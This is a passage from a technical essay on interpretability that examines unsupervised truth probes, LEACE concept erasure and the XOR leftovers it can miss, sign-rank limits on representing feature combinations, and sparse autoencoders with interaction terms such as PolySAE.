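|---|---|---|---|---|
| random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| random words | PCA | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's opinion | PCA | 68% | 69% | 85% |

The method could also remove the feature it is meant to find. The averages still contain *t*, because both texts in a pair include the same review. If the clusters separated positive reviews from negative ones, the texts ending in "positive" within a cluster would be all true or all false, and subtracting their average would erase truth. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the averages contain no information about the answer, and say that this seems to hold in practice. The assumption is doubtful for film reviews, and the method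 more likely succeeded because the random words were prominent enough to determine the clusters.

Cluster normalisation made almost no difference when the problem was the prompt's wording rather than a distracting feature. It also cannot distinguish what a model knows from what a character the model is simulating would know.

### Unsupervised probes in 2025 and 2026

*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) explains why CCS favours prominent features. Schouten and Bloem trained probes on Llama-2-7b with each term of the loss removed in turn. On five datasets where CCS was 87–100% accurate, the consistency term alone reached 60–70% accuracy, while the confidence term alone reached 81–100%. The confidence term pulls the probe towards directions along which the activations vary most, and in a well-made set of contrast pairs truth is often one of them.

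Their alternative searches for directions along which the sum of a pair's activations varies much less than the activations themselves. It is about as accurate as CCS and does not depend on random starting weights. But the XOR of the appended answer and a distracting word also cancels when the pair's activations are added, so this criterion does not single out truth either. Schouten and Bloem find that CCS is unreliable on datasets whose pairs do not isolate a single contrasting feature.

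CCS remains in use. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025), for example, adds measures of how robust the extracted knowledge is. But the basic difficulty also affects newer methods. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested CCS, PCA, prompting without labels and probes trained on an easier labelled task. With Llama 3.1 8B, most of these methods found the most salient feature instead of the one the prompt asked about. On statements by politicians and others, for instance, they identified political leaning well but judged factual accuracy badly. Combining several probes, or mixing supervised and unsupervised training, helped only partly.

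### What linear concept erasure guarantees

Subtracting group averages requires knowing whether each input has the feature. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derive an edit that needs labels only once, to fit it, and then applies to any input. They prove that the following two conditions are equivalent:

- No linear predictor of the feature has a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss, such as the one that logistic regression minimises.
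- The average activations are the same with and without the feature.

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the average activation the same for every value of the feature while changing the activations as little as possible. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the part correlated with the feature, and undoes the rescaling. For a yes-or-no feature, it removes a single direction.

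The guarantee covers the data as a whole, so it does not extend to a probe restricted to inputs with one value of *b*. Suppose *a* and *b* are independent and each is present half the time. LEACE then sends *u* to zero, so adding *a* shifts the activations by 2*w*′ if *b* is present and by −2*w*′ if it is absent, where *w*′ is what the edit leaves of *w*. The two shifts cancel on average, but a probe trained only on inputs where *b* is present can use the 2*w*′ shift to read *a*.

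The leftover is zero only if *w* is parallel to *u*. In that case, *b* changes only the length of the vector for *a*, and LEACE removes the interaction together with the feature.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this condition and shows that the problem does not come from using linear methods. If *a* and *b* are independent coin tosses and the activations contain only *a* XOR *b*, no classifier of any kind can predict *a* from the activations alone, but anyone who also knows *b* can work out *a* exactly.

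### Leftovers in practice

He and colleagues measured what LEACE leaves behind in image models. In their main test, they erased the presence of a chest tube from representations of chest X-rays that a hospital might share for diagnosing a collapsed lung. On the data used to fit LEACE, a linear probe's AUC for the tube was exactly 0.5. But classifiers that also received the diagnosis had an AUC of 0.77 among patients with the same diagnosis, compared with 0.87 before the erasure.

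Most of that came from nonlinear classifiers, which LEACE is not designed to stop. A linear classifier reached an AUC of 0.61, partly because He and colleagues had estimated the edit from other patients' images. When they fitted the edit to the same representations they tested, the linear classifier's AUC was 0.56 for patients without a collapsed lung and 0.53 for those with one.

What remains does not have to be an interaction, either. Most patients with a tube also had a collapsed lung. When two features are associated like this, making the average representations equal for patients with and without a tube forces them to differ between those patients within at least one diagnosis group, unless the representations lose their linear signal for the diagnosis.

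The linear test could also have missed an XOR, because it used the same weights for both diagnoses. An XOR shifts the activations in opposite directions in the two groups, so detecting it requires a separate probe for each group. In language models, a researcher who has erased *a* should likewise train one probe on inputs with *b* and another on inputs without it.

If *b* is known, removing the difference within each group solves this. A variant of LEACE from He and colleagues does so by removing up to two directions. For the balanced features above, these directions span *u* and *w*, so the edit erases both *a* and *a* XOR *b*. But it needs labels for both features, and the XOR of *a* with a third feature can still remain.

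The remaining XOR also matters when researchers erase a feature to test whether a model uses it. An MLP layer can recover *a* from *b* and *a* XOR *b* in one step, so a model that behaves normally after the erasure may still be using *a*. To limit this, Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of several language models. The loss of LLaMA-13B rose from 0.66 to 1.84 bits per byte, while erasing random directions had no measurable effect.

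Any XORs that survived did not let the model make up for the loss, but the model had no chance to adapt because the erasure came after training. Belrose and colleagues leave open whether a model trained under such erasure would learn to store the erased information nonlinearly.

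## How many features does a model have if combinations count?

Erasing one feature from a model can leave its XOR with every other feature in place, and there may be a great many of those. *N* features have *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairwise XORs, and 2^*N* − *N* − 1 XORs of two or more features. For 1,000 features, the numbers are:

| XORs of | Number |
|---|---|
| two features | 499,500 |
| three features | about 166 million |
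| two or more features | about 10^301 |

Marks worried about how this growth would affect a common way of using interpretability. Researchers collect candidate features with some property with little effort, narrow the list through more laborious study, and rely on what remains. To find out what a model believes, for example, they might collect every probe that separates true from false training statements, then discard those that detect something else, such as what educated people think is true.

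Suppose 20 unrelated features are constant across the training statements. The XOR of truth with any subset of them then matches truth, or its opposite, on every training statement. If all these XORs are readable, the first step yields about a million candidates (2^20) instead of one.

### Why no model can make every XOR readable

The strongest form of RAX also applies to the XORs it produces, so it eventually requires the XOR of every subset of the *N* features. Even if each round of XORs takes another layer, five layers are enough to combine 32 features.

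A theorem about tables of plus and minus signs shows that this cannot go on for long. Suppose *N* features vary freely, meaning that all 2^*N* combinations of them occur. Make a table with a column for each combination and a row for each XOR, including the single features and the XOR of no features, which is always false. Enter a minus where the XOR is true and a plus where it is false. For two features, the table is:

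| | neither | *a* only | *b* only | both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no features | + | + | + | + |
| *a* | + | − | + | − |
| *b* | + | + | − | − |
| *a* XOR *b* | + | − | − | + |

Each column of the table represents one text's activations, and each row represents a probe whose scores on those texts must have the signs in that row. The table's sign-rank is the smallest number of dimensions in which such activations and probes exist.

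Forster (2002) proved in *A linear lower bound on the unbounded error probabilistic communication complexity* that an *n* × *n* table *M* of +1s and −1s has a sign-rank of at least *n*/‖*M*‖, where ‖*M*‖ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which *M* can lengthen a vector. Any two rows of the XOR table agree in exactly half the columns, so the rows are perpendicular and the norm is √*n*. The sign-rank is therefore at least √*n*, or 2^(*N*/2).

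Forster studied communication between two computers, so the application to RAX is derived from the theorem and is not a result in the paper. A probe's constant acts as one more dimension, so LLaMA-2-13B's 5,120 dimensions count as 5,121. Linearly representing all the XORs of 24 features takes at least 4,096 dimensions, and 25 features take at least 5,793. If the model linearly represents 25 or more freely varying features at one token, it therefore cannot also linearly represent all their XORs. Marks's experiments involved at most three basic features at a time, so they do not conflict with the theorem.

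*Mathematical Methods in Theoretical CS Lecture 6*, by Hardt and Vijayaraghavan, presents the proof, which bounds one sum from below and above. Suppose *k* dimensions are enough. A lemma lets us transform the vectors, without changing the sign of any score, so that they all have length 1 and the activations spread evenly over the *k* dimensions. We then multiply each score by its sign in the table and add up the results. Every score has the right sign, so the sum equals the total of their absolute values, which is at least *n*²/*k* because the activations are spread evenly. But the sum can't exceed *n*‖*M*‖ for any vectors of length 1, so *k* must be at least *n*/‖*M*‖.

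The theorem requires probes that never make a mistake, whereas some of Marks's were only nearly perfect. Bindua, Hatami and colleagues (2026) show in *Lower Bounds for Approximate Sign Rank* that if each probe may be wrong on a fixed share of inputs, the number of dimensions needed grows no faster than *N* raised to some multiple of √*N*. For large enough *N*, this is far below Forster's bound of 2^(*N*/2). Their lower bound grows only in proportion to *N*. These results describe very large *N*. Even if the multiple were 1, the new upper bound would be lower than Forster's bound only above 256 features, where both are far larger than 5,120. The results therefore don't settle whether 5,120 dimensions could provide slightly imperfect probes for all the XORs of 25 features.

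We get a firmer limit if we require accurate scores instead of correct signs. If features vary independently and each is present half the time, the features and their XORs are all uncorrelated. To keep every score within 1/4 of the true 0 or 1, a probe must explain at least three quarters of the variance in its feature or XOR. Because every probe is a weighted sum of the same 5,120 numbers, these shares can add up to at most 5,120 across all probes. That allows about 6,800 features and XORs in total, enough for every XOR of 12 features but not of 13.

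### Pairs and sparse inputs

Pairwise XORs don't require exponentially many dimensions, because there are far fewer of them. *Variants on the minimum rank problem* (2011) gives Forster's bound for tables that are not square. For *K* XORs of freely varying features, the bound is about √*K* dimensions. For all pairs of 1,000 features, that is 707, fewer than the 1,000 dimensions already needed to read the features themselves. For all triples, it is about 12,900, more than LLaMA-2-13B has.

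This shows only that the theorem does not rule out the pairs, and 5,120 dimensions may still be too few for them. With accurate scores, the limit of about 6,800 quantities allows all the pairwise XORs of at most 116 freely varying features.

Real features do not vary freely, and a text presumably has only a small share of the features a model can represent. For sparse inputs, the number of possible combinations matters more than the number of XORs. If *R* combinations can occur, the same bound requires only about √*R* dimensions to read every XOR. With 1,000 features and at most two present, there are 500,501 combinations, and the bound falls from 2^500 to about 707. With up to three present, it is about 12,900. So even with quite sparse inputs, the strongest form of RAX can't hold in a model of this size, though the bound still allows the pairwise XORs.

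### How many features an additive code can store

Garg and colleagues ask a related question about additive codes: how many dimensions are needed to store *m* features if at most *k* are present at once? If the decoder may be nonlinear, about *k* log(*m*/*k*) dimensions are enough, a classical result from compressed sensing. More are needed if the features must be linearly accessible, meaning that for each feature, some weighted sum of the dimensions is within ε of the feature's value on every allowed input. They prove that about *k*² log *m* dimensions are then enough and that at least about (*k*²/log *k*) log(*m*/*k*) are necessary. The lower bound also holds for yes-or-no features that a probe only has to classify correctly.

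The extra factor of *k* comes from interference. If *d* is too small, some probe must respond to many other features by more than ε/*k* each, with the same sign. When *k* of those features are present, their combined effect exceeds ε.

The upper bound uses random directions. With the constants in its proof, 5,120 dimensions and errors below 1/2, the guarantee is:

| Features present at once | Features the code can store |
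|---|---|
| 3 | about 3 × 10^15 |
| 4 | about 485 million |
| 5 | about 362,000 |
| 6 | about 7,250 |

At ten, the guaranteed number is below 5,120, the number that would fit if each had its own dimension. These figures assume the worst possible input, where all the interference adds up. On most inputs much of it cancels, so a model can store more if occasional errors are acceptable.

Linear probes cannot read XORs from an additive code over the basic features alone. The code must also include combinations of features, and the choice of combination affects its sparsity. If three of 1,000 features are present, only three pairwise ANDs are true, but 2,991 pairwise XORs are true, because each of the three present features forms a true XOR with each of the 997 absent ones. A sparse code should therefore store the ANDs, so that probes can calculate the XORs from the ANDs and the basic features.

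Including even just the pairwise ANDs greatly reduces the number of features that fit. When three features are present, the code must hold six entries, the three features and their three ANDs, so the last row of the table applies. The 7,250 places fit 119 features and all their pairwise ANDs, compared with 3 × 10^15 features without ANDs. Giving every feature and every AND its own dimension would already fit 100 features. A code designed for ANDs might do better, since only certain sets of six entries can occur together. Garg and colleagues leave open what probes can read from codes that are not additive.

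### Three ways to count

The growth in combinations looks very different depending on what we count.

One way to count features is to count the functions that a probe can read. Three dimensions can be enough for a probe to read any of the sixteen yes-or-no functions of two features. Similarly, 4,095 dimensions are enough for all 2^4096 yes-or-no functions of twelve features, if the activations for the features' 4,096 combinations are in general position. Most of these functions have no simple description, and the model need not have computed any of them separately. Marks's worry applies fully to any method that accepts every accurate probe as a candidate feature.

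We could instead count the directions along which activations vary appreciably. At most 5,120 of these can be perpendicular, and both features and interactions contribute to the total variance. Suppose 1,000 independent features are each present half the time, and every pair has an interaction term a tenth as long as a single feature's effect. Each interaction has a hundredth of a feature's variance, but the 499,500 interactions together have about five times as much variance as all the features. For the features to account for 90% of the total, the interaction terms would have to be about 1.5% as long as the features' effects.

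A model has more room for combinations when its features are sparse, because most pairs almost never occur together. If only three of the 1,000 features are present on average, and each pair adds an extra vector a tenth as long as a feature's own, those extra vectors add less than 2% to the variance. A method that ranks by variance would therefore place few XORs near the top, unless a particular XOR was useful enough for the model to represent it strongly.

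Finally, we could count the features that later computation uses. Garg and colleagues point out that the next layer applies only as many linear probes as it has neurons, however many features are readable. In LLaMA-2-13B, the attention and MLP parts of a layer together take about 43,000 weighted sums of the residual stream, so a layer could not read each of 499,500 XORs separately. An exact count is difficult because a single sum can respond to many features at once. Researchers have not yet shown that a model uses any XOR of unrelated features.

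### Conjunctions in a dictionary

In practice, researchers often count features by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and counting the entries in its dictionary. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the standard equations:

*f* = σ(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ)

*x̂* = *W*_d *f* + *b*_d

The first line, the encoder, uses a nonlinear function σ, such as ReLU, to turn the activations *x* into a long list *f* of mostly zeros. The second line, the decoder, adds up the dictionary's vectors, weighted by *f*, to get *x̂*, an approximation of *x*. Training penalises error in *x̂* and a lack of sparsity in *f*.

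Because the decoder only adds entries together, an SAE can either leave an interaction out of its reconstruction or give it a separate entry. In the toy model whose third number is 0.1 when "Alice" and "not" are both present, the entries (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0) reconstruct everything except that 0.1. The squared error is only 0.01 out of 8.01, so fixing it would barely lower the training loss. But the XOR is then readable from the original activations and not from the reconstruction. The SAE can instead have a separate entry for "Alice" and "not" together, because the encoder's ReLU can make an entry respond only when both are present.

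Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, illustrate the same dilemma with "Starbucks". An SAE can give the name its own entry, which hides its relation to "star" and "coffee", or it can represent the name with the entries for "star" and "coffee" and fail to distinguish the company from a text that mentions both.

An SAE may learn entries for combinations even when the model's code is perfectly additive. For example, each activation could be the sum of one of ten colour vectors and one of ten shape vectors, all perpendicular and of length 1. A dictionary of 20 entries, one for each colour and one for each shape, reconstructs every input with two active entries, each with the value 1. A dictionary of 100 entries, one for each coloured shape, reconstructs every input with one active entry of value √2. If the penalty is the sum of the active values, it is 2 per input for the smaller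 dictionary and about 1.41 for the larger one, so it favours "red circle" over separate entries for "red" and "circle" when the SAE has enough entries.

The presence or absence of a dictionary entry for a conjunction is therefore not evidence for or against an interaction term in the model. The number of entries also depends on the dictionary size the researcher chose. Still, learned entries are better units than arbitrary directions. In all 18 combinations of model and behaviour that Ma and colleagues tested, the effects of SAE features on behaviour were closer to additive than those of matched rotations of the same features.

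### PolySAE

Koromilas and colleagues keep the SAE's encoder but let the decoder multiply. If *z*ᵢ is the activity of entry *i*, the reconstruction is

*x̂* = *b* + Σ *z*ᵢ*a*ᵢ + λ₂ Σ *z*ᵢ*z*ⱼ*b*ᵢⱼ + λ₃ Σ *z*ᵢ*z*ⱼ*z*ₖ*c*ᵢⱼₖ.

The first sum is the ordinary decoder. The second adds a vector for each pair of active entries, and the third adds one for each triple. In the toy model, the pair term could supply the missing (0, 0, 0.1) without a new entry.

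A dictionary of 16,384 entries has about 134 million pairs, too many to give each an independent vector. PolySAE therefore compresses the active entries into a short list of numbers, 64 for GPT-2 Small and 128 for the other models. It squares and cubes these numbers and maps the results back to the activations. For GPT-2 Small, this adds only about 3% more parameters, but it confines all the pair vectors to a space of at most 64 dimensions. PolySAE can capture patterns of interaction that pairs share, but not a separate direction for every pair.

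Koromilas and colleagues trained it on GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B, using three methods of enforcing sparsity. They tested the dictionaries by using a single entry to classify texts by topic, language, sentiment and other properties. The average F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was about 8 points higher than with ordinary SAEs. The gain was about 12 points on GPT-2 Small and 3 on Gemma. With five entries, the average gain fell to between 5 and 6 points.

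PolySAE did not improve reconstruction overall. Its reported errors were higher than an ordinary SAE's in seven of the twelve comparisons, lower in three and equal in two. On GPT-2 Small, compressing to more than 64 numbers didn't reduce the error either. If these activations contained large interactions that an ordinary SAE missed and PolySAE could express, PolySAE's errors should have been lower.

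Of the about 50 million pairs among the 10,000 most active entries, 292,361 had a non-negligible learned interaction. GPT-4o-mini judged 70,000 of these and gave 8,550 a score above 0.9 for matching the concept that the two entries jointly suggest, such as "Starbucks" for "star" and "coffee". However, it scored texts in which both entries were active, and such texts might match the combined concept regardless of the learned interaction. Koromilas and colleagues report no comparison with pairs that lack an interaction.

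They also stress that the strength of the pair terms barely correlates with how often the entries occur together (*r* = 0.06), whereas the covariance of ordinary SAE entries correlates strongly (*r* = 0.82). The high correlation is expected, because covariance depends directly on how often entries are active together. Arbitrary pair terms would also give a correlation near zero.

In a steering experiment on GPT-2, for 21 of 27 combined concepts, PolySAE's directions raised the target word in the model's predictions more than an ordinary SAE's did. For "Canada" and "oil", the steered model completed a sentence about a controversial pipeline with "Keystone XL". But the researchers steered by adding the two entries' ordinary vectors, without the pair term, and they drew the 27 concepts from examples that PolySAE had handled well.

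### Integration features

Claflin uses a second network to predict what the SAE failed to reconstruct. Its linear part is another weighted sum of the SAE's features, and its nonlinear part uses their products. Claflin calls the combinations this network finds "integration features" and proposes that neural networks encode them alongside the identities of individual features.

He first trained the second network on an already trained SAE with 50,000 features, using layer 16 of OpenLLaMA-3B. It reduced the reconstruction error on validation data by 23.4%, but 95.5% of the correction came from the linear part. The SAE in this comparison could use only its 250 most active features, which probably left more error for the linear part to correct.

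Training both networks together reduced the error by 41.3% compared with an ordinary SAE. Claflin also replaced the model's activations with the reconstructions and measured how much the next-token predictions changed, using KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The reductions relative to the ordinary SAE were:

| Part added | Reduction in KL divergence |
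|---|---|
| linear only | 50.9% |
| nonlinear only | 8.6% |
| both | 51.9% |

Claflin emphasises that the nonlinear part alone achieves about a sixth of the total improvement with 3% of the parameters. But the nonlinear part adds only one percentage point once the linear part is present. The linear part performs the same operation as an SAE's decoder, so its much larger contribution is not evidence of interactions.

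The nonlinear part may not measure pure interactions either, because the formula as Claflin prints it also contains the squares of single features. He notes that the design mixes combinations of different sizes, and that the texts that most activated the integration features gave little idea of what those features mean. These texts often ended in "that" or a punctuation mark. The results come from one layer of one model with three billion parameters.

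### Interactions in the model or in the decoder?

A product term can improve a reconstruction even when the model's code is perfectly additive, because it can correct mistakes made by the encoder. Suppose features *a* and *b* add vectors *p* and *q* of length 1, with a dot product of 0.5. The encoder uses each feature's own vector as its weights and subtracts 0.5 before applying ReLU:

| Features present | Entry for *a* | Entry for *b* | True activations | Additive decoder |
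|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *a* only | 0.5 | 0 | *p* | *p* |
| *b* only | 0 | 0.5 | *q* | *q* |
| both | 1 | 1 | *p* + *q* | 2*p* + 2*q* |

A decoder that is correct for single features returns twice the correct value when both features are present. Subtracting (*p* + *q*) times the product of the two entries makes every row exact, even though the activations contain no interaction.

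With two features, a better encoder would avoid the problem by making each feature's weights perpendicular to the other feature's vector. When thousands of features share a few thousand dimensions, no linear encoder can avoid all interference, so there may always be some errors that product terms can correct. The small nonlinear gains in Claflin's experiment could come from feature interactions in the model, from these corrections, or from both.

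PolySAE's gains in classification are even less direct evidence, because the classifiers use the encoder's output, and the encoder has the same form as an ordinary SAE's. Training with the new decoder produced different entries, which may well be more useful, but an ordinary SAE could in principle have had them too. Some of the gain may also come from PolySAE's decoder passing even its linear term through a shared set of perpendicular directions. On GPT-2 Small, requiring these directions to be perpendicular raised the F1 score from 75.0 to 77.9, compared with 67.1 for the ordinary SAE.

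Two controls would help separate these explanations. Setting λ₂ and λ₃ to zero while keeping the rest of the decoder would show how much the products contribute. Training PolySAE on artificial activations from a known additive code would show how large the gains can be when there are no interactions to find.
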